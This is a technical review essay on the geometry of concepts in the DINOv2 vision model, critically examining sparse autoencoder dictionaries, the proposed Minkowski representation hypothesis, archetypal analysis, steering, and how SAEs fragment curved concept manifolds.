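All of these measurements describe a dictionary, which depends on the SAE as well as on DINOv2. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, argue that every SAE design builds in assumptions about how concepts are arranged, and that these assumptions affect which concepts the SAE can find.

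The opposed pairs are probably the clearest example. An SAE's weights can't be negative, so if DINOv2 has a single axis that runs from black shirts to white ones, the SAE needs two atoms to describe it. Such an axis would be largely consistent with the linear picture. Fel and colleagues count the pairs as compatible with that picture in one place and as evidence against a Grassmannian arrangement in another. Lines are more ambiguous. A line's orientation repeats every 180 degrees, so if DINOv2 represents it as a flat circle, horizontal and vertical lie exactly opposite each other. Two opposed atoms could therefore be the ends of an axis or two points on a circle, and their dot product would be the same in both cases.

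As Fel and colleagues also suggest, the singular values decay quickly because DINOv2's activations vary much more along some axes than along others. Training the dictionary minimises squared error, so it places more atoms where there is more variance to reproduce. The decay therefore reflects the overall spread of DINOv2's activations, but it is little evidence about individual concepts.

Uneven variance would also flatten the centre of the distribution of dot products. Random vectors whose variance has a participation ratio of P typically overlap by about 1/√P. At P = 100 the overlap is 0.1, nearly three times that of directions spread evenly over 768 dimensions. Both of the study's baselines spread their directions evenly. A more demanding baseline would use random directions with the same covariance as the activations, much like the Gaussian control that Ansuini and colleagues used for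 intrinsic dimension. This baseline would probably explain part of the flatter centre, but it couldn't easily produce pairs that are almost exactly opposed.

With 32,000 atoms, training may assign several near-copies to one common direction, which would produce the tight clusters. If so, a smaller dictionary would contain fewer near-copies. The clusters could also be fragments of concepts that occupy several dimensions. Fel, Kowal and Byun later reported in *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers* that most concepts in the vision models they studied are multidimensional.

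The correlation of 0.28 is weak evidence, as the study more or less acknowledges in a footnote. A small positive value could easily come from the method. Multiplying co-use by similarity for every pair of atoms and adding up the results gives the total squared length of the reconstructed activations, which can't be negative. That sum includes each atom paired with itself, so it doesn't strictly force a positive correlation across pairs of different atoms.

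### Which atoms do different tasks use?

People usually apply DINOv2 by training a linear probe, a single layer that reads the frozen activations and performs some task. If W contains the probe's weights, its output is

Y = AWᵀ ≈ Z(DWᵀ),

so each atom makes its own contribution to each output. Fel and colleagues measured an atom's importance as its average weight multiplied by its dot product with the relevant row of W. They did this for ImageNet classification, for segmentation on the ADE20k dataset (assigning a category to each part of a scene) and for depth estimation on the NYU dataset, where the probe sorts distances from the camera into 256 bins.

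The tasks mostly use different atoms. Classification uses a large and scattered part of the dictionary, probably because it has many classes to tell apart, while segmentation and depth estimation use smaller and more compact groups. Each task's 100 most important atoms are more similar to one another than atoms in general are, and their eigenvalues fall off faster than those of a random selection. Fel and colleagues conclude that each task relies on a low-dimensional subspace.

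Some of this follows from how they chose the atoms. An atom gets a high score partly because it points the same way as the probe's weights. If 100 otherwise unrelated atoms each have a dot product of 0.5 with the same direction in the probe, any two of them will have a dot product of about 0.25. A random set of atoms isn't selected this way, so comparing against one makes the contrast look larger than it should. Atoms chosen with a random probe of the same rank would be a fairer control.

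The content of the groups is harder to dismiss. The 50 most important atoms for segmentation are all active along the outlines of things, such as animal ears, the edges of towers and the spines of sea urchins. The top 500 atoms form an arc when plotted on their first two principal components, though this may be an artefact of the method.

To study the atoms most important for estimating depth, Fel and colleagues altered images in five ways and recorded how the atoms' activity changed. They used a median filter (which suppresses shadows), an overall blur, a high-pass filter that emphasises geometric patterns, an edge enhancement and a geometric warp. The atoms fell into three groups. One responded mainly to warping and high-pass filtering and seems to detect converging lines. Another responded mainly to the median filter and seems to detect shadows and gradual changes in light. The third was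 sensitive to both kinds of blurring, which suggests that it detects changes in texture or sharpness. People use all of these cues to judge depth with one eye. But many atoms responded to a mixture of cues, so the groups overlap.

### Features that fire elsewhere

For several ImageNet classes, including rabbit, fox and cat, one of the three most important atoms is active over much of the image except on the animal itself. It stops being active when the animal is removed, so it isn't a background detector. Fel and colleagues call these atoms "Elsewhere" concepts.

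To find out which part of the image drives such an atom, they used a method called RISE. It hides random parts of the image, runs the model and records the atom's activity. After 8,000 runs, the score of location i is

E[f(x ⊙ m) | mᵢ = 1],

the average activity f over the runs in which the mask m left location i of the image x visible. The highest scores were on the animal, where the atom itself is inactive.

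A patch of grass can contain information about a rabbit because attention mixes the tokens in every layer. The classifier can use this information because it averages all the patch tokens and combines the result with the class token. Evidence in the grass therefore counts as much as evidence on the rabbit, and it might still be available if something covers part of the animal.

The atom's meaning is less certain. Fel and colleagues interpret it as a learned negation, roughly "there is a rabbit, but not here", though in the ICLR version of the study they also mention a simpler possibility, that evidence for the class is just spread over the rest of the image. The SAE could also contribute to the pattern. Only a handful of atoms can be active on each token, and atoms for fur, ears and rabbits may already cover whatever a general "rabbit in this picture" atom would add on the rabbit itself.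 The general atom would then be inactive on the animal even if the network represents the same information there. Measuring how far the raw activations on the rabbit extend along the atom's direction would help to distinguish these explanations.

Each "Elsewhere" atom is an ordinary direction, so these atoms are consistent with the linear representation hypothesis. But they undermine the common practice of highlighting the patches where an atom is active and assuming that the atom describes what is in them. Here, that practice would probably lead someone to conclude, wrongly, that the classifier recognises rabbits by the grass.

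### Features found only on registers

Some atoms are active only on certain tokens. To find them, Fel and colleagues averaged each atom's activity at each of the 261 token positions over 1.4 million images and computed the entropy of the resulting profile. An atom that is equally active at every position has an entropy of ln 261, or about 5.6. An atom that is equally active on the four registers and nowhere else has an entropy of ln 4, or about 1.4, and one that is active at only a single position has an entropy of zero.

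Most atoms had high entropy. The exceptions included atoms tied to one side of the image, a single atom that was active only on the class token, and hundreds that were active only on registers. The class-token atom is active in every image and seems mainly to mark the token as the class token. According to Fel and colleagues, the register atoms respond to properties of the whole image, such as lighting, motion blur, artistic style or wide-angle lens distortion.

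This gives some support to the idea that registers store information about the whole image and aren't only a place for large activations. The evidence comes from the images that activate each atom most, so it depends on the researchers' judgement, and it doesn't show that later layers use the information. The number of register atoms isn't surprising, since registers make up 4 of the 261 tokens and a proportional share of 32,000 atoms would be about 490. The class token's share would be about 120, so it is more unusual that it has only one. One possible reason is that the class token mostly represents what is in the image, and can use the same atoms as the patches to do so.

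### The shape of a single image

The remaining measurements don't use the SAE, so its assumptions can't have influenced them. They concern the cloud of points formed by the 256 patch tokens of one image.

Position is an obvious possible explanation for this cloud's shape. For each layer, Fel and colleagues trained a linear classifier on activations from a million images to predict which of the 256 positions a token came from. The predictions were almost always correct up to about layer 8 of 12, then accuracy dropped sharply. Each classifier learns one direction per position, and the stable rank of these 256 directions fell steadily with depth, to about two in the last layers. The rank fell in much the same way when the researchers instead averaged all the tokens at each position, so the decline doesn't depend on the classifier.

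A position in the image always has two coordinates, so the intrinsic dimension is two at every depth, but the linear dimension falls with depth. In the early layers, the positions point in many different directions and are easy to tell apart. By the end, they lie on an almost flat sheet whose axes correspond roughly to left–right and up–down. Neighbouring positions are close together there, so differences in image content can easily blur them, which may be why exact position can no longer be decoded but "on the left" still can. The three always-on atoms fit well with this sheet, so they are the part of the dictionary's departure from sparsity with the best independent support.

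Position explains only a small part of the variation among an image's tokens. A few principal components account for most of the variance, and position corresponds mainly to the third and fifth. The strongest components reflect the content of the image. If we display the first three as red, green and blue, the colours change gradually within an object and more abruptly at its edges. Fel and colleagues removed position from a picture of a rabbit by projecting its tokens onto the subspace orthogonal to the position directions, and the coloured map kept its structure. The projection removes only the position information that a linear classifier can detect, so nonlinear traces of position may remain.

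The researchers also computed one set of principal components for five photographs of snow leopards. The leopards' tokens fell in the same region across the photographs, despite differences in pose and lighting.

Fel and colleagues argue that the smoothness must be real, because principal component analysis is linear and can't bend the data. They are right about the method, but neighbouring patches of a photograph usually look alike, so any representation that changes continuously with the picture would produce a fairly smooth map. Comparing these maps with ones from an untrained network would show how much smoothness DINOv2's training adds. The longer version of the study often uses "locally connected" to describe the set of tokens where the ICLR version uses "smooth", and "locally connected" seems to fit the evidence better.

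A low-dimensional cloud is also compatible with the linear representation hypothesis, because all the patches of an image may draw on the same few atoms. The gradual transitions fit the hypothesis a little less well. Sparse features can fade in and out, but the hypothesis doesn't predict that patches will form a continuum between a few extremes. The researchers proposed an alternative, the Minkowski representation hypothesis, to explain that continuum.

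## Are visual concepts regions rather than directions?

Fel and colleagues propose that the patches of a photograph form a continuum between a few extremes because each token is a mixture of those extremes, which they call archetypes. An activation would be the sum of several such mixtures, for example one for the kind of animal and one for the position in the image. They call this the Minkowski representation hypothesis, after the Minkowski sum, the set of all points we can get by adding one point from each of several sets. If the hypothesis is correct, a concept is an archetype or the region around it, and an activation can express the concept only up to a limit.

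### Mixtures that add up

The hypothesis starts from a list of c archetypes, each a point in activation space, with many more archetypes than dimensions. It divides the list into m groups, called tiles. The weighted averages of a tile's archetypes, with non-negative weights that sum to one, fill a polytope Pᵢ. This is a flat-sided shape such as a triangle or a pyramid, or its equivalent in more dimensions. Two conditions apply:

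- The set X of possible activations is the Minkowski sum P₁ ⊕ … ⊕ P_m.
- Each activation uses only a few tiles: x = Σ zᵢAᵢ over a small set S of tiles, where the rows of Aᵢ are the archetypes of tile i and the weights in zᵢ are non-negative and sum to one.

In the ICLR version, Fel and colleagues add a third condition, that archetypes of the same tile tend to be active together. In the longer version, they leave this condition out of the definition and treat it as a consequence of the tiles.

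Suppose that activations have only three numbers. An animal tile contains the archetypes rabbit (6, 0, 0), cat (0, 6, 0) and fox (1, 1, 0), and a position tile contains left (0, 0, 2) and right (0, 0, −2). Take a token that is 80% rabbit, 10% cat and 10% fox, and 90% left and 10% right:

- animal: 0.8 · (6, 0, 0) + 0.1 · (0, 6, 0) + 0.1 · (1, 1, 0) = (4.9, 0.7, 0)
- position: 0.9 · (0, 0, 2) + 0.1 · (0, 0, −2) = (0, 0, 1.6)
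- activation: (4.9, 0.7, 1.6)

The possible activations fill a triangular prism. It has six corners, such as "rabbit on the left" and "fox on the right", but five archetypes are enough to describe it. The difference grows quickly with more tiles, since three tiles of ten archetypes each can produce up to 1,000 corners from 30 archetypes.

In an SAE, the weight on a rabbit atom has no upper limit and can rise while every other weight stays the same, whereas under the new hypothesis the weight on rabbit can't exceed one and rises only if the weights on cat and fox fall. But a tile with two archetypes, one of them at the origin, is a direction whose weight stops at one, so a sparse sum of directions with bounded weights is a special case of the new hypothesis. Fel and colleagues therefore describe the new hypothesis as a refinement of the linear representation hypothesis and avoid claiming that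 their results contradict it.

The two conditions are not fully compatible, because the first adds a point from every tile while the second uses only a few tiles. For example, if two tiles are line segments, each running one unit from the origin along its own axis, their Minkowski sum is a filled square. But if each activation may use only one of the tiles, the possible activations form an L. Fel and colleagues allow for this by letting different inputs select different tiles, which makes X a union of several Minkowski sums. This is a weaker claim, because a Minkowski sum of polytopes is always convex (it contains the straight line between any two of its points), but a union of such sums need not be.

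### Concepts as regions in psychology

The idea that concepts are regions comes from cognitive science. In *The Geometry and Dynamics of Meaning*, Peter Gärdenfors describes his theory of conceptual spaces, in which people sort information into domains such as colour, shape, space and force, each with a geometric or topological structure. *Cognitive Metaphysics* gives the example of sounds, which we can place in a space with axes for pitch and loudness, where nearby sounds also sound alike.

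Within a domain, the theory models a category as a convex region, so if two shades are both red, every shade between them is red too. In *Spaces in the Brain*, Balkenius and Gärdenfors (2016) acknowledge that this may seem a strong assumption, but they say it holds with remarkable regularity for perceptual categories such as colours, tastes and vowels. They argue that convex categories are easier to learn and help people communicate.

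Convex regions also fit psychological research on prototypes, which found that people regard some members of a category as more typical than others. If we assign every object to its nearest prototype, the region around each prototype is convex. The points closer to prototype p than to prototype q lie on one side of a flat boundary halfway between them, and so form a half-space, which is convex. The region for p is the overlap of these half-spaces for every other prototype q, and an overlap of convex sets is convex.

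Tiles correspond fairly well to Gärdenfors's domains, and regions within a tile to his concepts. Archetypes match prototypes less closely, because an archetype is a corner, while a prototype is usually a central member of its category. A robin might be a prototypical bird because it is average in most ways, but a set of bird archetypes would more likely include an ostrich and a hummingbird. Fel and colleagues reconcile the two by noting that focal points are often extreme.

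In *On convex decision regions in deep network representations*, Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues (2023) report some evidence for convex regions in neural networks. They studied models of images, sound, text and human movement. Their main image model was data2vec, a transformer trained without labels. They trained a linear classifier on its last layer to sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes, then measured, at every layer, how convex the set of activations assigned to each class was.

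They used two scores. For the Euclidean score, they drew a straight line between two activations of the same predicted class, placed ten evenly spaced points on it and ran each through the remaining layers. The score is the share of these points that received the same class. For the graph score, they found the shortest path between the two activations through a nearest-neighbour graph and calculated the share of intermediate points that belong to the class.

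Tětková and colleagues found that both scores were well above what random labels would give, and that training the whole network on the labels generally raised them. But the random baseline for the graph score is about one divided by the number of classes, so it is very easy to beat with 1,000 classes. Convexity before this training correlated only weakly with how well the network later recognised each class (0.22 and 0.24), accounting for about 5% of the variation.

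Class regions in the last layer are convex by construction. A linear classifier chooses the class with the highest score, so a flat boundary separates each pair of classes and each class occupies an intersection of half-spaces. Convexity scores also don't distinguish regions from directions. If a network represented "rabbit" as a single direction and a classifier applied a threshold along it, the rabbits would occupy a half-space, which is convex. Evidence for the Minkowski hypothesis would have to show more than convexity, namely bounded regions with a few corners.

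### Where attention produces averages

Fel and colleagues' main theoretical argument is that attention produces the geometry they propose. A head's output for one token is a weighted average of the value vectors, Σⱼ αⱼvⱼ, with positive softmax weights. For example, if three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0, their weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The output therefore lies in the convex hull of the value vectors. In the hypothesis's terms, the head is a tile and the value vectors are its archetypes.

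The next step is a linear map W, possibly followed by a constant shift b. Because the weights sum to one,

W(Σⱼ αⱼvⱼ) + b = Σⱼ αⱼ(Wvⱼ + b).

The map changes the archetypes but not the weights, so the result is still a weighted average of the mapped archetypes. Finally, the layer adds the outputs of its heads. Each head's output lies in its own polytope, so the total lies in the Minkowski sum of these polytopes.

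This shows that the outputs lie inside the sum. To show that they fill it, Fel and colleagues assume that each head can produce every possible set of positive weights. DINOv2's base version doesn't meet the condition they give for this. It has 12 heads, so each query has 64 numbers, and for fixed keys these can't generate every pattern of scores across 261 tokens. The outputs might still fill most of the hull, since many different sets of weights give the same average, but the proof doesn't show that they do.

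Attention is often concentrated on a few tokens, so the output lies close to the hull of those tokens' value vectors, which is a smaller polytope. If one token's score exceeds all the others by 10, the output is within about 1.2% of the full hull's diameter from that token's value vector. As attention shifts from one group of tokens to another, the outputs trace out a union of small polytopes instead of one large one.

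### From one attention layer to a whole network

The argument concerns the output of a single attention layer, but researchers study activations in the residual stream, the running total a transformer forms by adding each layer's output to the token's previous activation. The previous activation varies from token to token, so adding it does more than shift the polytope. It also determines the token's query, which means the attention output varies with it. Because the two are linked, their sums include only some of the combinations that a Minkowski sum would contain.

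The MLP layers between the attention layers apply a nonlinear function to each token separately, which can bend a flat face into a curved one.

Normalisation causes a similar problem. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of a token's numbers and divides by their standard deviation, which gives every token the same length. The tokens then lie on a sphere, or on an ellipsoid once the network has applied a learned scale to each axis. The straight line between two points on such a surface runs through the inside, so no token can be an exact weighted average of other tokens. Fel and colleagues point out that many normalisation steps become linear maps after training. Batch normalisation does, because it then uses fixed values, but LayerNorm still computes a new mean and standard deviation for every token. The hypothesis can therefore hold only approximately for activations taken after LayerNorm.

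The most serious gap is probably that the value vectors change with each image. A head computes them from the image's tokens, so a photograph of a rabbit and a photograph of a truck give it two different polytopes. The hypothesis needs one list of archetypes for the layer's entire activation space, so the polytopes' corners would have to recur across images, and attention doesn't guarantee that. Without a shared list, the description isn't compact either, because 12 heads with 261 value vectors each supply 3,132 archetypes to describe the 261 tokens of one image.

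The proof also doesn't establish the sparsity that the second condition requires, because every head contributes to every token, so S includes all the tiles. The same proof applies to a transformer with random weights, so it can't explain anything DINOv2 has learned.

Fel and colleagues suggest that DINOv2's training objective might encourage tokens to behave as mixtures of shared landmarks. During training, the model compares its class token with 128,000 learned prototypes and its hidden patches with another 128,000, and a softmax converts each set of similarities into weights that sum to one. However, the tokens pass through a small three-layer network before this comparison, so the prototypes aren't points in the space of the tokens. The weights also describe how similar a token is to each prototype, and the token need not equal the prototypes' weighted average.

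### Three tests on DINOv2

Fel and colleagues tested the hypothesis on the last layer of DINOv2's base version, using tokens from ImageNet's validation images. They call the results of their three tests "compatible evidence, not proof". That seems about right for one test, but it seems to overstate the support from the other two.

In one test, they compared two routes between pairs of tokens. The straight line quickly left the region where other tokens lie, while the shortest path through a graph of nearest neighbours stayed close to that region. They measured distance by the angle between activations, so the fact that the line cuts through the inside of LayerNorm's ellipsoid doesn't by itself explain the result. They argue that the result supports the Minkowski sum, because a path along the faces of several polytopes would also consist of short straight pieces that look curved overall.

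But a Minkowski sum of polytopes is convex, so if the activations filled one, every point on the straight line would be a possible activation. Any evidence the result provides is therefore against the first condition as written, and the result is easier to reconcile with a union of separate sums. That evidence may be weak, because in a space with many dimensions a straight line can be far from all the sampled points even when the underlying set is convex. The graph path, by contrast, could hardly stray from the data, because its stops are real tokens. Running the same comparison on points sampled from a known polytope would show what to expect from a convex set.

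The second test uses archetypal analysis, a method that Cutler and Breiman introduced in 1994. If A stacks the activations, the method looks for weights Z and archetypes D such that

A ≈ ZD and D = SA,

where every row of Z and of S is non-negative and sums to one. Each archetype is thus an average of real activations, and each activation is approximately an average of archetypes. Fel and colleagues' SAE already imposes a constraint much like the one on D. What is new is that the weights in Z must sum to one. This is the simplest case of the Minkowski hypothesis, with a single tile.

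With about ten archetypes per image, archetypal analysis reconstructed the tokens at least as well as the SAE. Fel and colleagues find this striking because, in a high-dimensional space, a random point almost never falls inside the convex hull of a few others. But the comparison favors archetypal analysis, because it selects new archetypes for each image while the SAE uses the same dictionary for every image.

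The tokens of one image also vary mainly along a few principal components, and this alone could explain much of the success of archetypal analysis. Ten archetypes span at most nine dimensions, and the best nine principal components always reconstruct the tokens at least as well. If archetypal analysis did nearly as well as those components, it would be good evidence that the cloud of tokens has a few corners, since the convex hull of ten points from a round nine-dimensional cloud covers the cloud poorly. Comparing archetypal analysis with the SAE can't show this, and it doesn't test the distinctive part of the hypothesis, that several tiles add together.

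Finally, Fel and colleagues computed how often each pair of archetypes was active together. When they sorted the table of results by cluster, bright blocks appeared along its diagonal, which they interpret as tiles. Sorting by cluster tends to produce some blocks in any table, so the result needs a shuffled control. It is also unclear whether tiles would produce blocks. Suppose there are two tiles, each with two archetypes, and all four archetypes are active in every token. The weights are t and 1 − t in one tile and s and 1 − s in the other, where t and s are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The average product of two weights is then 1/6 within a tile and 1/4 across tiles. Archetypes from different tiles are therefore *more* active together, because the weights within a tile have a fixed sum and one falls when the other rises. Blocks that match the tiles would appear only if different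 tokens use different tiles.

Fel and colleagues predict that the archetypes group by attention head and that the subspaces of different heads add up, but they haven't checked either prediction. Both would be more direct tests, because they would use what the heads compute instead of guessing the tiles from the finished activations.

### Can we recover the tiles?

Even if the hypothesis were exactly true, we might not be able to tell from the activations alone which archetypes produced them. For example, a regular hexagon with sides of length one is the Minkowski sum of three segments of length one, at 0, 60 and 120 degrees, each of which supplies two opposite sides. The same hexagon is also the Minkowski sum of an equilateral triangle with sides of length one and an upside-down copy of it, each of which supplies three sides.

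One description of the network has three properties that each vary between two extremes, as position varies between left and right, while the other has two properties, each a mixture of three archetypes, as in the animal example. Both descriptions allow the same set of activations, so data about which activations can occur cannot show which one is correct.

Fel and colleagues prove a general version of this with support functions. The support function of a set gives, for each direction u, the furthest that the set extends in that direction:

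h(u) = max over x in the set of u · x.

When we add sets, their support functions add too, so splitting X into polytopes means writing its support function as a sum of others, usually in more than one way. The paper's simplest example is a rectangle, which is the sum of a horizontal and a vertical segment. We can cut the horizontal segment into two shorter ones at any point without changing the sum. This ambiguity is fairly harmless because the directions never change, and a hexagon better illustrates how serious the ambiguity can be. The paper's proof is also somewhat too broad, since it assumes that subtracting one support function from another gives a support function, which isn't always true. A triangle, for example, is a sum only of smaller copies of itself, apart from shifts.

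The archetypes' locations are also ambiguous in every case, because adding the same vector to all the animal archetypes and subtracting it from all the position archetypes leaves every activation unchanged. We can work out the difference between rabbit and cat from the data, but not where either archetype lies. This makes it harder to argue that a concept is a point.

The problem is easier in practice than the mathematics suggests, because we usually know how often each activation occurs as well as which activations are possible. If properties vary independently and evenly, three segments and two triangles distribute activations differently over the hexagon, and a statistical method could use this difference to tell them apart. Fel and colleagues emphasise that we can also record the attention weights and the output of each head, where the parts are still separate. They conclude that interpretability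 tools should examine the computation that produced a layer's activations as well as the activations themselves.

### What the hypothesis predicts about steering

Steering means changing an activation while the model runs to change its output. The usual method adds a multiple s of some direction v to the activation a, giving a + sv, and the linear picture sets no limit on s. Under the Minkowski hypothesis, steering has a natural end point, because an activation can't be more rabbit-like than the rabbit archetype.

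In the earlier example, suppose that a token's animal part is the fox archetype (1, 1, 0), and we steer it along the first axis, which we take for the rabbit direction. The distance to the rabbit archetype (6, 0, 0) starts at 5.1. After five units it has fallen to 1, and after ten it is back to 5.1. Now suppose we move towards the archetype itself:

a′ = (1 − t)a + t · rabbit, with t between 0 and 1.

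The distance falls steadily to zero and the process ends. Fel and colleagues illustrate this contrast with a schematic but did not test it experimentally. They suggest it could explain why other researchers found that steering with SAE directions stops helping, or starts to do harm, at large multiples.

That isn't the only possible explanation. Later layers normalise each token, so a large enough added vector dominates the result, and increasing it further has almost no effect. Such activations also never occur in training, so the network's output may deteriorate. Both effects would occur even if concepts were perfectly linear. Steering towards an archetype avoids overshooting only because we cap t at one.

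A more telling prediction is that, if archetypes are real, the best multiple should depend on the starting point. A token that is already 80% rabbit should need a much smaller push than one that is mostly fox, and the effect should peak at the same archetype for both. Moving the whole activation towards "rabbit" would also erase the token's position, so the test should change only the animal part, by adding the rabbit archetype minus the token's current animal mixture. Shifting all the animal archetypes together leaves this difference unchanged, so that ambiguity doesn't affect the edit, but choosing the wrong tiles, as could happen with the hexagon, would make the edit wrong.

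### How flat-sided shapes can look smooth

Polytopes have flat faces and sharp corners, which seems inconsistent with the smooth curves that other researchers report, but the corners may be too slight to notice. A regular polygon with 12 corners departs from the circle around it by at most 3.4% of the radius, and noise in real activations could easily hide that. Adding polytopes together also tends to produce a rounder shape. For example, the sum of 12 equal segments in evenly spaced directions is a 24-sided polygon that departs from a circle by less than 1%.

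A smooth curve can also come from an attention head that averages a few fixed value vectors. In one example, 12 value vectors are spaced evenly around a circle of radius one, and the vector at angle θⱼ has a score of 2 cos(θ − θⱼ), where θ is a property of the query token, such as the angle of an edge. The vector nearest to θ receives up to 55 times the weight of the opposite one, and the rest fall in between. As θ makes a full turn, the weighted average traces almost exactly a circle with a radius of about 0.70, which never touches the edges or corners of the polygon formed by the vectors.

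This makes the two pictures compatible but weakens the hypothesis. The archetypes limit where the loop can be, but they do not explain why the activations form a loop, since many other curves would fit inside the same polygon. The hypothesis also implies that the centre of the circle is a possible activation, because it is a weighted average of the archetypes, yet no angle of the rotating edge corresponds to it. Looking for activations in such gaps is a better test than checking whether the outline looks smooth.

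The archetypes also become arbitrary in this case. If activations are spread evenly around a circle, archetypal analysis with 12 archetypes can return a 12-sided polygon at any rotation with the same error, so different runs would give different archetypes. If the cloud of activations has real corners, the archetypes should be similar across runs.

We can also check by measuring intrinsic dimension. Weighted averages of ten archetypes in general position can fill a nine-dimensional region, but the loop for an angle has an intrinsic dimension of one, no matter how many archetypes we need to surround it.

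## What does a sparse autoencoder do with a curved concept?

One number can locate a point on a loop, but an SAE has no coordinate that runs around the loop. It must reconstruct the loop using only atoms with non-negative weights. The flat circle that the rotating edge traces shows how many atoms this can take.

### Rebuilding a circle from straight directions

Suppose that n atoms point at evenly spaced places on the circle and that only one may be active at a time. For a point at angle φ from the nearest atom, the best weight is cos φ times the radius, which leaves an error of sin φ times the radius. The worst case is a point halfway between two atoms, where φ = π/n. The worst relative error is therefore

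sin(π/n).

If a sparse autoencoder has evenly spaced atoms around a circle and reconstructs each point with only one active atom, the worst-case error is 38% of the radius with 8 atoms, and reducing it to 5% takes 63 atoms. Two signed coordinates, cos θ and sin θ, reconstruct every point exactly.

An SAE can score well on the usual measure of quality, the share of variance it reproduces, and still break a circle into pieces. With 8 atoms, the squared error averaged over the circle is only 5%, so the SAE would reproduce 95% of the variance. But the reconstruction is eight short line segments. As the edge turns smoothly, the reconstructed point stays on one segment for 45 degrees and then jumps to the next. Concepts with more coordinates need far more atoms. On the surface of a sphere, an error of 5% takes at least about 1,600 atoms.

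Allowing only one active atom is a harsh restriction. If two neighbouring atoms can be active together, four atoms (u, v, −u and −v) reconstruct the circle exactly. An SAE could therefore represent a flat circle with just these four atoms, but training pushes it to use more.

### Why a sparsity penalty favours many atoms

Many SAEs minimise the squared error plus a penalty, λ Σ zᵢ, on the sum of the weights. With the four-atom solution, a point on the unit circle midway between u and v needs a weight of 0.71 on each, or 1.41 in total. An atom that pointed straight at it would need a weight of only 1. If n atoms share the circle and the two nearest ones rebuild each point, the total weight averages

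tan(π/n) / (π/n).

All three solutions reconstruct the circle exactly, but the penalty falls as the number of atoms grows, from 1.27 with 4 atoms to 1.05 with 8 and 1.006 with 24. SAEs that limit the number of active atoms similarly favor solutions with more atoms, because an atom that isn't used for the circle can represent something else in the image.

In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained SAEs on points from a circle and gradually increased the number of atoms. The atoms spread out around the circle, each active on a shorter arc, and the loss kept falling slightly until there were dozens of them. Researchers call this tiling, which is unrelated to the tiles of the Minkowski hypothesis.

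### Each design assumes a geometry

Along with the penalty, the encoder is part of the explanation, because it limits the region of activation space where each atom can be active. Hindupur and colleagues study this region, which they call the atom's receptive field. For an atom to stand for one concept, its receptive field has to match the concept's activations. An SAE design that allows only certain receptive fields can therefore isolate only concepts of certain shapes.

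In a ReLU SAE, the standard design, an atom's weight is max(0, w · x + b), so the atom is active on one side of a flat boundary. On a circle, that side is an arc, so the atom can pick out a range of edge angles as long as all edges are equally strong. If strength varies, the range changes with it. For example, suppose an atom is active where r cos φ > 0.9, with r the strength of the edge and φ the angle from the arc's center. The atom covers 26 degrees on either side at strength 1 and 63 degrees at strength 2, and it is never active at strength ½.

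Hindupur and colleagues demonstrated a related failure with clusters of points in a plane, some close to the origin and some far from it. They measured how well each atom matched a cluster by its F1 score, which is 1 when the atom activates on every point in the cluster and no others. ReLU atoms scored 1 on a cluster that a straight line could separate from the rest, but at most 0.5 on one that a straight line couldn't.

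A TopK SAE keeps the k largest weights and sets the others to zero. Whether an atom is active then depends on its weight relative to the others, which is determined mostly by direction, so a TopK SAE handles varying strength better. However, it uses the same k for a patch of clear sky as for a patch of a crowded street. In a test with five clusters that occupied between 6 and 126 dimensions, TopK SAEs explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k exceeded the cluster's dimension.

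Hindupur and colleagues also propose a design called SpaDE, which measures an activation's distance to a set of learned prototypes and rebuilds the activation with weights that sum to one. On DINOv2 activations for ten ImageNet classes, SpaDE's best atoms matched the classes more closely than the other designs' best atoms did. The experiment tested only how well 200 atoms could find clusters, so it provides little evidence about curves.

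SpaDE has its own weakness, as *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) points out. If an activation is the sum of a point on one circle and a point on another, SpaDE needs a separate prototype for each pair of points. With 60 positions on each circle, that takes 3,600 prototypes, while an SAE that adds atoms needs 120. Giving each circle its own set of weights that sum to one would avoid the problem, as the Minkowski hypothesis does with its tiles.

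### Shattering, capture and dilution

Bhalla and colleagues tested which solution SAEs learn when many curved concepts overlap. They built artificial data from eight kinds of manifold, including circles, spheres, doughnut surfaces, Möbius strips and helices. They made six variants of each kind and placed them at random orientations in a 128-dimensional space. Each data point was the sum of one point from each of four manifolds, plus a little noise. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 atoms on two million of these points, with k between 3 and 25.

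They distinguish three outcomes:

- **Compact capture:** a small, fixed group of atoms is active all over the manifold and together spans the flat space that contains it. The four-atom circle comes close to this.
- **Shattering:** each atom is active only on its own small piece, as with 63 atoms that take turns around the circle.
- **Dilution:** many atoms have wide, overlapping pieces, so several are active at every point and no small group accounts for the whole.

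The test for capture kept only the few atoms that best explained one manifold's contribution and measured how well the SAE's remaining output matched that contribution. The manifolds shattered when k was very small, were captured best when k was moderate, and were diluted when k was large.

The best value of k is less clear. The paper places it near 4, but atoms form the cleanest groups at about 8 to 16. The higher range is easier to explain, since four of these manifolds together occupy about ten linear dimensions on average.

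The definition of capture also accounts for some of the failure to achieve it. It allows a manifold only as many atoms as it has linear dimensions, which is two for a circle. But the atoms' weights can't be negative, so a circle centred on the origin needs at least three.

Bhalla and colleagues prove that capture must occur under certain conditions, but real dictionaries are unlikely to meet them. One condition is that k atoms span exactly the manifold's k-dimensional flat space. Another is that no two atoms in the dictionary have a dot product larger than 1/(2k − 1) in absolute value, which is 0.2 when k is 3. DINOv2's dictionary far exceeds this limit because it contains pairs of almost exactly opposed atoms, with dot products near −1.

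### What happens in a real model

The researchers then studied Llama 3.1 8B, a language model. They wrote sets of sentences that differed in one respect, such as the temperature, a person's age, a colour or the day of the week, and recorded the activations at one layer. The activations for most sets formed simple curves or surfaces. They decomposed the activations with SAEs of five designs, which had 32,768 or 65,536 atoms and reproduced at least 85% of the variance.

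None of the designs captured the manifolds compactly. Adding atoms kept improving the reconstruction of a manifold, well past the number of its linear dimensions. For calendar years, some atoms followed the last digit and were active once every ten years, while others followed the decade. For temperature, Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* shows an atom labelled "Cold weather and its effects" at one end of the curve and an atom for extreme heat at the other. Both labels are accurate, but a reader couldn't tell from either that there is a scale.

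Bhalla and colleagues conclude that current SAEs dilute manifolds. They studied one layer of one language model and chose concepts they expected to vary smoothly. But the incentives that produce this result don't depend on language, so dilution in vision models would not be surprising.

### Regrouping atoms by when they are active

If a manifold is spread over many atoms, a researcher might recover it by finding out which atoms belong together. Comparing their directions isn't enough, because atoms that describe the same concept can be perpendicular, as u and v on the circle are.

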